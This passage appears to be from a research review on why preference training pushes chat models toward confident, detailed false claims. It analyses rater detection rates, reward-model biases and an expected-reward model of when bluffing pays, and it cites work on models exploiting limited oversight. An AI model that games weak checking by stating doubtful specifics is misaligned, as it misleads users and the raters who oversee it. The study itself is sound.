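The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect, because the most relevant experiments vary an answer's tone rather than its level of detail. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either with authority, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. In other prompts, they told models to use complex or simple language. One group of people rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and a separate group rated how assertive and complex they were.

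Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Instructions to sound knowledgeable or use complex language raised quality ratings slightly, and cautious answers got the lowest ratings. Raters also noticed fewer errors in assertive answers. Sounding knowledgeable seems to raise ratings, but Hosking and colleagues point out that people may also see an answer as more assertive because it is good.

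Reward models also tend to favour answers that don't express uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, including general knowledge and mathematics questions. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without a hedge.

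This affects how a model learns to handle a detail it is unsure of. It could state "27 April 1949" without a warning, give the date with a warning, or say only "the late 1940s". The last two options are honest, but a reward model that penalises warnings discourages the second, and if raters also prefer exact dates, their ratings discourage the third.

Unusual details may also earn higher ratings. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for biases in seven small and medium-sized model judges. One was a tendency to treat new or unusual information as more important or more accurate than familiar information. Rewriting wrong answers to exploit the biases it found raised the judges' error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average, and tests suggested that added length was not the reason. The average covers many biases, so the effect of unusual information alone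 could be smaller or larger.

### Words without new content

Hosking and colleagues also plotted quality ratings against length for 900 texts, which included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, then fell. Longer texts usually contained more content as well as more words, so the curve can't show whether raters preferred the extra content or the extra words.

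Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to separating them. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They then told GPT-4o to make each answer longer without changing anything else, and finally to shorten the longer version. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

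In the 89 pairs with a clear winner, people chose the longer version 33.7% of the time. Four reward models chose it 60.1% of the time on average. With so few pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points either way, but it is clearly below half.

The short answers here were supposed to keep all the information. The concise answers in the human comparisons by Hu and colleagues left some out, which may explain why they nearly always lost. Together, the two results suggest that people like additional information but dislike additional words, while reward models tend to give higher scores for both.

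The separation of length from information is not perfect, because it is difficult to lengthen a text without adding information. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short version says that regular exercise is good for the heart, builds muscle and reduces stress. The long version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. If many of the long versions contained such additions, people rejected some extra detail along with the extra words.

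A second test compared broad answers with specific ones. GPT-4o wrote two answers of about the same length to each of 100 questions about research on language technology. One touched on many aspects without explaining any of them, and the other explained the most relevant aspect in depth. The human judges mostly chose the specific answer, but the reward models chose the broad one about 61% of the time.

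So reward models may mostly favour answers that cover many points, even if they say little about each, rather than specificity as such. This would matter considerably for false claims, because "She won recognition for her work" is much harder to get wrong than a named prize with a year. A reward model that favours breadth could therefore increase the number of claims while making each one less likely to be false. The test has two weaknesses: the judges were three of the paper's own authors, who knew what they were testing, and all four reward models came from the same collection of training data.

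Comparing winning and losing answers in ordinary use provides rougher evidence. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, making the winners 20% longer. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239 words, making the winners 36% longer. The prompts and answers also differed between the two datasets, so the judge may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

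Some of this difference may come from layout, because longer answers often have more lists and bold text. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in bold text, it preferred the bolded version 89.5% of the time. The judge's instructions may matter too. In another collection, where GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following separately, the winning answers were only 13% longer than the losing ones.

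Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either about 171 or about 477 words. A model without length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at both lengths. An older model, DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but chose it much more often when it was long. Several recent models, whose developers had selected training data to remove length bias, were more likely to reject the correct answer when it was long.

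Reward models therefore don't always favour longer answers, and developers can even overcorrect for length bias. But the long solutions in this test explained the same calculation in more words, whereas a long biography adds new facts. A reward model that penalises wordy mathematics could still reward a biography for containing more dates and prizes.

### When the more informative answer is wrong

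Most of these experiments vary length or information and keep correctness roughly constant. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies how models judge answers to questions about pictures when detail and truth conflict directly.

One of their examples pairs a picture of a park bench with a question about the park's name, which can't be seen in the picture. One answer says so, while the other gives a name and claims that it is carved into the bench. Human annotators chose the first answer and the model judge chose the second. When the same model answered the question itself, it correctly replied that the picture didn't show the name.

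To measure how common this is, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative. They didn't show it the picture, and they told it to ignore correctness. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more informative answer, and checked how often model judges agreed with people in each group.

On one benchmark, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This 59-point gap was one of the largest, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a gap of about 41 points. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's overall agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

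Length explains some, but not most, of the gap. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 59 to 44.6 points.

They also tried to make the judge check the answers before choosing. The model had to correct both answers against the picture, combine them into a single reference text, and compare the original answers with it. GPT-4o's agreement with people in the difficult cases rose from 26.3% to 45.3%. This gives the limited-checking hypothesis some support, but the judge still sided with the more informative answer in over half of these cases. Some of the reference texts probably contained errors, but Zou and colleagues report that the judge sometimes chose a more informative wrong answer even when its reference text was accurate. Better checking therefore seems to weaken model judges' preference for false detail without removing it.

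The study provides much less evidence about people, because it treats the human choice as correct by definition, even if the annotator fell for an invented detail. On the same benchmark, people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of pairs. They may have chosen some of the less informative answers for reasons other than accuracy, such as clarity, but the test would still count the judge's disagreement as a preference for information over truth.

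### People who know the right answer

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) came close to testing whether people still prefer a detailed answer when they know it is wrong. Participants compared estimates of different widths. One question was how much the US federal government had spent on education in 1987. The true figure was $22.5 billion, and the two estimates were "$20 to $40 billion" and "$18 to $20 billion". Most participants preferred the second estimate, although only the first contained the true figure.

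The participants knew the true figure when they chose, so they couldn't have mistaken the narrow estimate for a correct one. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people will accept some error in exchange for a more precise and informative answer. This is probably the best evidence for the separate-cause hypothesis in human raters, because the participants preferred a narrow answer even when they could check it completely.

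However, the upper end of the narrow estimate was only $2.5 billion below the true figure, while the middle of the wide range was $7.5 billion above it. Someone who took the middle of each range as a best guess would have been closer to the truth with the narrow one, so it was reasonable to find that estimate useful even though it was strictly false.

Some false claims in long answers are similar. A birth date for the composer that is wrong by one day still gives the reader more information than "the late 1940s". A rater might reasonably prefer it even after looking up the date. In Ellinger and Groh's tests, many of the models' wrong dates had the right year. But an invented prize or marriage is not close to any true fact, and a reader who believes it is worse off than one who never saw it. Yaniv and Foster's result therefore gives little reason to expect raters to accept such inventions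 after checking them.

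## How many false claims raters notice

Yaniv and Foster's participants knew the true figure when they chose between two estimates, but people who rate AI answers usually have no list of true facts to check against. A rater can only mark down a composer's biography for a false claim about a prize after noticing that the claim is false, which usually means looking it up.

The detection rate is the share of false claims that a rater notices. No study seems to have measured it directly for long answers, which would require listing every false claim in a set of answers and recording which ones ordinary raters spotted. The closest measurements compare how often raters and more careful checkers find any factual error in an answer, and they suggest that the detection rate is low.

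### What crowdworkers missed

The most useful human data come from a 2023 study in which Hosking and colleagues had five models, including Llama 2 13B, write answers in different styles. They paid crowdworkers to mark which types of error each answer contained, including factual errors, and asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully annotated 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude answers where the model refused to respond.

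| Style requested from the model | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary answers) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors almost five times as often as the workers did in ordinary answers, eleven times as often in authoritative answers, and less than twice as often in cautious ones. The workers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, even though those had the fewest.

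Hosking and colleagues conclude that people trust assertive text more and so miss more of its errors. But the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual statements, which gave the workers less to check. The workers may also have marked some errors in cautious answers that weren't there, since an answer that expresses doubt invites suspicion.

Another of their tests shows how such false alarms can arise. They showed workers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and told them to judge facts regardless of the request. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less factual, yet the workers reported more factual errors in them. Apparently, a bad overall impression leads people to report errors they haven't found. They may also stop looking for errors when an answer makes a good impression.

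The percentages in the table count answers with at least one error. They are not detection rates, because nobody matched the workers' marks to particular false claims. A worker who spotted one false claim out of four would get full credit, and so would one who objected to a true claim in an answer that had an error elsewhere. If every mark was correct, the workers identified about 21% of the faulty ordinary answers and 9% of the faulty authoritative ones.

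A single worker may spot errors at a somewhat higher rate than the combined rate. Each answer had four annotations, and the researchers used the majority verdict, counting a tie as half an error. If each worker independently has a 30% chance of spotting an error in a faulty answer, the combined rate is about 22%. For the authoritative answers, an individual chance of about 18% would give the combined rate of 9%.

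The researchers' own figures are also imprecise. They annotated 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the rate for ordinary answers could easily be off by ten percentage points. But even a true rate of 10% would be more than twice what the workers reported. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

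Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. When one answer in a pair belonged to a different prompt, workers rated it lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. Recognising a refusal takes no research, and workers agreed closely about which answers were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less closely about which answers contained factual errors (0.64).

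### The cost of looking things up

The workers had little time to check facts. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.60 to check each pair of answers for errors, and the median pay across their experiments was a little over £13 an hour. If that rate applied to error checking, workers typically spent less than three minutes on each pair, checking both answers for seven types of error. That is enough time to look up one or two doubtful statements, but not all of them.

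Checking every claim is far more expensive. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, or about 11 cents per claim. Checking 100,000 pairs of answers at $8 a pair would cost $800,000, not including the cost of deciding which answers were better. An automatic check with SAFE costs about $0.49 per answer but takes about 28 minutes. Checking the same 200,000 answers with SAFE would cost about $98,000 and take more than ten years if the checks ran one after another. Developers can run many checks at once, but a 28-minute delay is still awkward in reinforcement learning, where training has to wait for the rewards.

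Giving raters more time may not help much. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, sometimes with retrieved evidence or a model's explanation. The time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.099), and when they had only an explanation, longer times went with lower accuracy (−0.539). People may spend longer on harder claims, so this doesn't prove that extra time is useless, but it suggests that rereading a persuasive explanation is a poor substitute for evidence.

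The same people were also too sure of their wrong judgements, with an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rater who feels fairly sure that a false claim is true has little reason to check it.

Raters may do better if they expect errors. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested a warning about hallucinations on 419 people, who rated the accuracy of genuine text and of text with minor or major hallucinations. The warning lowered their ratings of the hallucinated text but had no significant effect on their ratings of the genuine text. General suspicion should have lowered both, so people seem to have some ability to recognise false content but don't use it unless prompted.

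### Why extra text is reassuring

A rater who doesn't search has to judge an answer from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. Its 301 participants saw questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were hard enough that the three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) got 37% to 50% of them wrong.

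The researchers summarised the results as the chance that a participant is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

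A second experiment varied the length of the explanation. For some questions, participants saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", with a median of 9 words. For others, they saw the statement with a short explanation of about 24 to 34 words or a long one of about 64 to 115 words. The answer stayed the same, so the extra words could not make it more accurate. Participants' confidence still rose with the short explanation, and rose further with the long one.

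Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (a score of 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57), and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference. Both scores are lower than those for ordinary explanations, perhaps because the experiment assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" regardless of whether the model was right. When Steyvers and colleagues instead selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

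This experiment used one answer with supporting text, whereas a biography makes dozens of separate claims. Added details may still have the same effect in a biography. For example, a paragraph about the composer's teachers could make her birth date seem more reliable without giving the reader any way to check it.

The models in these experiments are old, but people still trust wrong answers from newer ones. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Liao and Sundar found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Options for verifying the information could make people more sceptical. PCWPlus.hu's *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, in which 3,132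 people answered hard questions about visual details in films. With unreliable AI advice, people gave correct answers a third as often and were more than twice as confident.

People can even find misleading answers more informative. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory. They also rated it as more collaborative, so they may partly have been rewarding a pleasant conversation. Either way, their ratings of informativeness weren't closely tied to truth.

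### Whether longer answers hide errors better

A low detection rate could stay the same or fall as answers get longer. It would stay the same if a rater had some fixed chance of noticing each false claim, for example because the claim contradicts something the rater already knows. It would fall if a rater had time to look up only a few claims per answer.

The earlier estimates of false claims in GPT-4o's biographies show how much this matters. Suppose one rater notices 20% of all false claims, and another looks up five claims at random and notices only the false ones among those five.

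| Length of biography | False claims | Noticed / missed at a fixed 20% | Noticed / missed with five look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.6 |
| 200 words | 2.3 | 0.5 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 2.0 |
| 500 words | 7.1 | 1.4 / 5.7 | 0.5 / 6.7 |

Both raters miss far more errors in the 500-word biography than in the 100-word one, so missed errors can increase even if the detection rate never falls. The raters differ more in how many errors they notice. The first finds over one more error in the longer biography, which is a reason to mark it down. The second, whose detection rate falls from 33% to about 7%, finds only about 0.2 more, so the two biographies look almost equally accurate to this rater.

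Time limits make the second pattern plausible for very long answers, but the available data don't show it clearly. Hosking and colleagues found that workers reported more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest texts than in medium-length ones. So the workers noticed, or at least suspected, some additional errors in long texts. But the researchers didn't report how the error rates they measured themselves varied with length, so we can't calculate what share the workers noticed.

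Wu and Aji (2023) provide a better comparison in *Style Over Substance*, where they planted errors in answers of two lengths. They had GPT-4 answer 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, in about 100 words and in about 50. Some answers were correct, some had about three minor errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers, and some had about three major errors. The researchers reviewed every answer and corrected those that did not follow the plan.

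The judges included 377 crowdworkers, 20 people with at least a master's degree whom the researchers call experts, and two models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. They compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Types of answer that won more often got higher ratings, so the drop in rating for answers with errors roughly shows how much the judges penalized the errors.

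| Judge | Cost of major errors, 50 words | Cost of major errors, 100 words | Cost of minor errors, 50 words | Cost of minor errors, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 33 | 66 | 18 | 59 |
| Experts | 197 | 270 | 156 | 138 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 621 | 245 | 276 |
| Claude-1 | 270 | 341 | 161 | 138 |

For every judge, the same number of major errors lowers ratings more in the longer answers, while minor errors show no consistent pattern. If extra text hid errors, they would lower ratings less in the longer answers, so there is no sign that judges overlook more errors in longer texts at these lengths. This is weak evidence about a 500-word biography, because even the longer answers here take less than a minute to read. A drop in rating also depends on both whether a judge noticed an error and how much the judge minds it.

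### Noticing an error and not minding it

A rater can fail to penalise a false claim because they did not notice it, as in the limited-checking hypothesis, or because they noticed it and preferred the answer anyway, as in the separate-cause hypothesis. The preference data look the same in both cases.

This ambiguity affects one of Hosking and colleagues' best-known results. While one group of workers looked for errors, another group rated the same answers for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating, and found that refusals lowered it the most and factual errors much less.

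The people who rated quality weren't told to check facts, so many of them probably never noticed the errors. Their ratings therefore don't show that people care little about false claims.

The workers who looked for errors also gave each answer an overall rating, and these ratings correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. People therefore seem to care more about errors once they have looked for them, which supports the limited-checking hypothesis. The support is fairly weak, though, because workers who disliked an answer for some other reason may have reported more errors in it.

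Costello and colleagues found that after a model had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, later corrections reversed the effect. The experiment did not show whether people who changed their minds would also have lowered the high ratings they had given the model.

The distinction is clearer in Wu and Aji's study, because readers can spot some of the major errors in its answers without research. One answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. The study's Elo ratings can be used to estimate how often a judge would prefer one type of answer to another, counting a tie as half a win.

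| Judge | Correct long answer beats long answer with major errors | Long answer with minor errors beats correct short answer | Long answer with major errors beats correct short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Experts | 83% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 65% | 21% |
| Claude-1 | 88% | 68% | 40% |

The crowdworkers barely distinguished a correct answer from one with several absurd mistakes, and they slightly preferred the long answer with mistakes to a short correct one. They could have noticed the mistakes without looking anything up, but apparently many didn't read closely, even though they had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Their choices agreed with the experts' hardly more often than by chance.

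The experts did much better with major errors, but they rated a long answer with three minor errors about the same as a short correct one. They may have missed the invented names and wrong numbers, or they may have thought that twice as much advice outweighed a few small mistakes. The ratings are consistent with both explanations. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

GPT-4 clearly noticed many errors, since it almost always preferred a correct long answer to a long one with major errors. Yet it usually preferred a long answer with minor errors to a short correct one. Wu and Aji read its written justifications and found that in some cases it had identified factual errors and still chose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one.

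The instructions may have encouraged this. They told the model judges, including GPT-4, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, but gave no rule for weighing detail against accuracy. A judge equally able to find errors might choose differently if its instructions put accuracy first.

Wu and Aji had judges rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4's judgements of accuracy improved significantly, but the crowdworkers' did not. Judges who rate accuracy separately don't have to trade it off against detail, which should help those who notice errors but give them too little weight. It helps much less if they don't notice the errors. The contrast therefore suggests that the crowdworkers' main problem was failing to notice errors, while GPT-4's was at least partly giving too little weight to errors it had found, although the separate question may also have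 made GPT-4 look harder for them.

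## When adding an uncertain detail raises the expected rating

Adding an uncertain detail can raise an answer's rating either because raters miss errors or because they tolerate them. A simple calculation can show when each is enough. It uses made-up numbers and doesn't come from any of the studies.

### The expected gain from one claim

Suppose a chat model is writing the composer's biography and could add that she won a certain prize in 1983. The claim is true with probability $p$. If the rater accepts the claim, the answer's rating rises by $b$, which reflects how much the rater values detail. If the claim is false and the rater notices, the rating falls by $c$. The rater notices a fraction $d$ of false claims (the detection rate) and never mistakes a true claim for a false one.

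| Outcome | Probability | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | $p$ | $+b$ |
| The claim is false and the rater misses it | $(1-p)(1-d)$ | $+b$ |
| The claim is false and the rater notices | $(1-p)d$ | $-c$ |

The rater accepts the claim in the first two cases, which have a combined probability of $1-(1-p)d$. The expected gain from including it is therefore

$$G = b\,[1-(1-p)d] - c\,(1-p)d = b - (1-p)\,d\,(b+c)$$

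The last term contains $b+c$ because a noticed error costs the answer twice: it loses the credit $b$ and also pays the penalty $c$. Including the claim pays when $G$ is above zero, which means that $(1-p)\,d\,(b+c)$ must be less than $b$. Dividing by $d(b+c)$ and rearranging gives

$$p > 1 - \frac{b}{d\,(b+c)}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability of being true that a claim needs before it is worth including. It depends on the ratio of $b$ to $c$ and on $d$, so doubling both $b$ and $c$ changes nothing. With $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, the threshold is 0.75 if the rater notices every false claim and 0.5 if the rater notices half of them. At a detection rate of 25% it reaches zero. Below that it is negative, so every claim pays, even one that is certainly false. In general, this happens once

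$$d < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same cut-off for an AI agent that could mislead an auditor, apart from a term for the resources used to prepare a report. Crowdworkers identified so few faulty answers that detection rates below 25% are plausible for them.

Training makes highly rated answers more likely, so if a certain kind of claim raises ratings on average, the chat model will make more claims of that kind without having to calculate the expected rating. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues use "incentive" in the same limited sense in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026).

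### Ten candidate claims

Suppose the chat model could put ten claims in the biography, and their probabilities of being true are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. It includes every claim that raises the expected rating. The penalty $c$ is 3 throughout.

| Taste for detail ($b$) | Detection rate ($d$) | Threshold | Claims included | Expected false claims | Expected precision |
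|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 7 | 1.04 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.2 | below zero | 10 | 3.09 | 69% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 7 | 1.04 | 85% |

The expected number of false claims is the sum of $1-p$ over the included claims. It rises ninefold when detection falls from 100% to 20%, even though the chat model's knowledge is unchanged.

Halving the detection rate, so that the rater misses half of the errors, produces the same seven claims as tripling the value placed on detail. In the second case the rater notices every error, but an accepted claim raises the rating as much as a noticed error lowers it. Nobody could tell from the biographies which kind of rater had shaped them. Asking the raters to list the false claims would help, because the first rater would find about 0.5 per biography and the second would find all 1.04.

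If a trained model keeps stating things it has almost no chance of getting right, limited checking is a more likely explanation than raters who strongly favor detail. With full detection, a claim raises the expected rating only if its chance of being true exceeds $c/(b+c)$, which is above zero as long as noticed errors lower the rating at all. For a claim with a 5% chance of being true to meet that threshold, raters would have to value an accepted claim more than 19 times as much as they mind a false one. With weak detection, the ratio can be much lower. Near misses, such as a birth date that is wrong by one day, are an exception. If a rater gives them some credit, $c$ is negative and including the date raises the expected rating even when the rater looks it up.

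The calculation also shows how far a rating can differ from an answer's real worth to the rater. With a detection rate of 20%, the ten-claim biography earns 7.5 points on average and the five-claim biography earns 4.7. If the rater could see every error, the ten-claim biography would get −2.4 and the five-claim one 3.6. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that when raters see only part of what a model has done, training on their choices favours what looks best to them, which may not be what is best. The gap would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly, since they could then discount doubtful claims without checking them, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

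### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the limited-checking hypothesis, $d$ is low and $b$ is modest compared with $c$. The separate-cause hypothesis is that $b$ is so large compared with $c$ that adding a doubtful claim raises the expected rating even when $d$ is 1.

The predictions of the two hypotheses differ most clearly when checking improves but the taste for detail stays the same. If limited checking is the cause, raising detection from 20% to 100% cuts the expected number of false claims by 89%, from 3.09 to 0.34. If taste is the cause, raters already notice the errors and tolerate them, so better checking leaves the number at about 1.04. Some errors would remain even under the limited-checking hypothesis, because a claim with an 85% chance of being true is still worth making. A few remaining errors would therefore be weak evidence for a separate cause. Claims that were more likely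 false than true would be stronger evidence.

Weakening the preference for detail while checking stays poor is a less useful test, because both hypotheses predict fewer false claims. If detail added nothing to the rating, no uncertain claim would raise the expected rating under either hypothesis. The hypotheses differ somewhat in how quickly the number of false claims should fall. With full detection, lowering $b$ from 3 to 1 removes the two least certain of the seven claims. With a detection rate of 20%, lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.75 removes nothing, and lowering it to 0.5 removes only one of the ten claims, leaving 2.29 expected errors. $b$ would have to fall below about 0.19 to reduce the answer to five claims.

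If raters noticed no errors, every claim would raise the rating by exactly $b$. A weaker preference for detail would then not favor dropping false claims over true ones, so the chat model's answers might get shorter without containing a smaller share of false claims.

A third position is that the two causes work jointly. The threshold subtracts $b/(b+c)$ divided by $d$, so halving the detection rate doubles the effect of any change in taste. The ten claims show what this can do:

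| | Full detection | Half detection |
|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | 5 claims, 0.34 false | 7 claims, 1.04 false |
| $b = 3$ | 7 claims, 1.04 false | 10 claims, 3.09 false |

Either change alone adds 0.70 expected false claims. Together they add 2.75, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Starting from the worst case, correcting either one removes 2.05 expected false claims, and these two reductions sum to 4.10, more than the total increase. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the errors by percentage between taste for detail and poor checking. How much the two changes interact depends on the ten probabilities, and a different list could make the interaction smaller. On the joint view, better checking should help a lot but leave more doubtful claims than the limited-checking hypothesis predicts, and a weaker taste for detail should then remove some of those.

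### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a similar threshold from exam scoring. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can only help. They argue that language models are always in this position during development, because developers try to raise scores on tests that work this way. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They also note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

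In the notation used here, such an exam has $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $d = 1$, so the threshold is zero. The grader catches every error, but guessing still raises the expected score because errors carry no penalty. This is close to a pure case of the separate-cause hypothesis, with an exam in place of the rater.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

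$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$. This is the same rule as before with $b = 1$, $c = t/(1-t)$ and $d = 1$. A threshold of 0.75 requires a penalty of 3, as in the first row of the ten-claim table. (Their preprint prints 2 for this case, but the formula and the journal version give 3.)

If the grader misses some errors, the threshold that the scoring really creates falls to

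$$p > 1 - \frac{1-t}{d}$$

If $t = 0.75$ and raters catch half of false claims, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A heavier penalty can bring the threshold back to 0.75, but it would have to be 7 at this detection rate and 19 if raters caught 20% of false claims. Agarwal and colleagues also reason that deterrence depends on both the chance of being caught and the punishment, an idea they take from a 1968 paper on crime by the economist Gary Becker. But a penalty of 19 would also heavily penalize true claims that a rater wrongly marks as false, a mistake the calculation assumes raters never make.

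The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much the penalty can matter. On 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and mostly declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, but any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the order. In another test, GPT-5 answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. Its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, so with a penalty of 1 point per error its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

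Each of these questions has one short answer, whereas raters of long answers both check poorly and tolerate errors. The one exception among the ten tests, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, and 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user. "I don't know" could easily get the lower score. A judge that follows these instructions may therefore rate a reply with errors it has noticed above "I don't know", and it can also miss errors.

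### Whether training follows the incentive

An incentive in the reward doesn't always affect the chat model's behavior. Earlier researchers had trained models with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a stated threshold $t$, and found that the models ignored the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to GRPO's division of rewards by their spread. Suppose half of a group's answers are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". The rewards are −1 and 0 with a penalty of 1, and −9 and 0 with a penalty of 9. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the spread, which gives −1 and +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Most groups in the paper's training runs contained only one or two different rewards.

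He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards and penalties, but less early in training than later. A single small model then learned to follow the threshold. As $t$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. The original problem should affect long answers less, because answers with dozens of claims rarely get only two different scores.

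Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether a simple comparison of rewards predicts what a model learns. In one task, a model had to judge whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, without any check. Answering "buggy" earned a different reward, but only if the model also gave an input that made the function fail. When the function has a bug, the comparison predicts that the model will keep looking for such an input if the expected reward for trying is larger than the guaranteed reward for falsely answering "correct".

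Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model almost always taking the unchecked option, but most runs well below it did. Some runs just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at finding valid answers during training. In a control condition, the reward for trying was random but had the same average value at the start. At 95% of the threshold on one set of logic puzzles, all four runs with real checking recovered, while all four with random rewards ended in bluffing.

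So $p$ can change during training, and the two causes of false claims affect it differently. By the formula for $G$, raising a claim's probability of being true from 0.70 to 0.90 adds $0.2 \times d(b+c)$ to its expected rating. With $b = 1$, this is 0.8 points with full detection but only 0.16 with a detection rate of 20%. Poor checking therefore rewards doubtful claims and also removes most of the reward for making them more accurate. With full checking, a strong taste for detail increases the reward for accuracy, and the same improvement adds 1.2 points when $b = 3$. Two raters whose ratings initially lead to identical seven-claim biographies could therefore end up with quite different models after long training, if the models can become more accurate, for example by searching or reasoning for longer.

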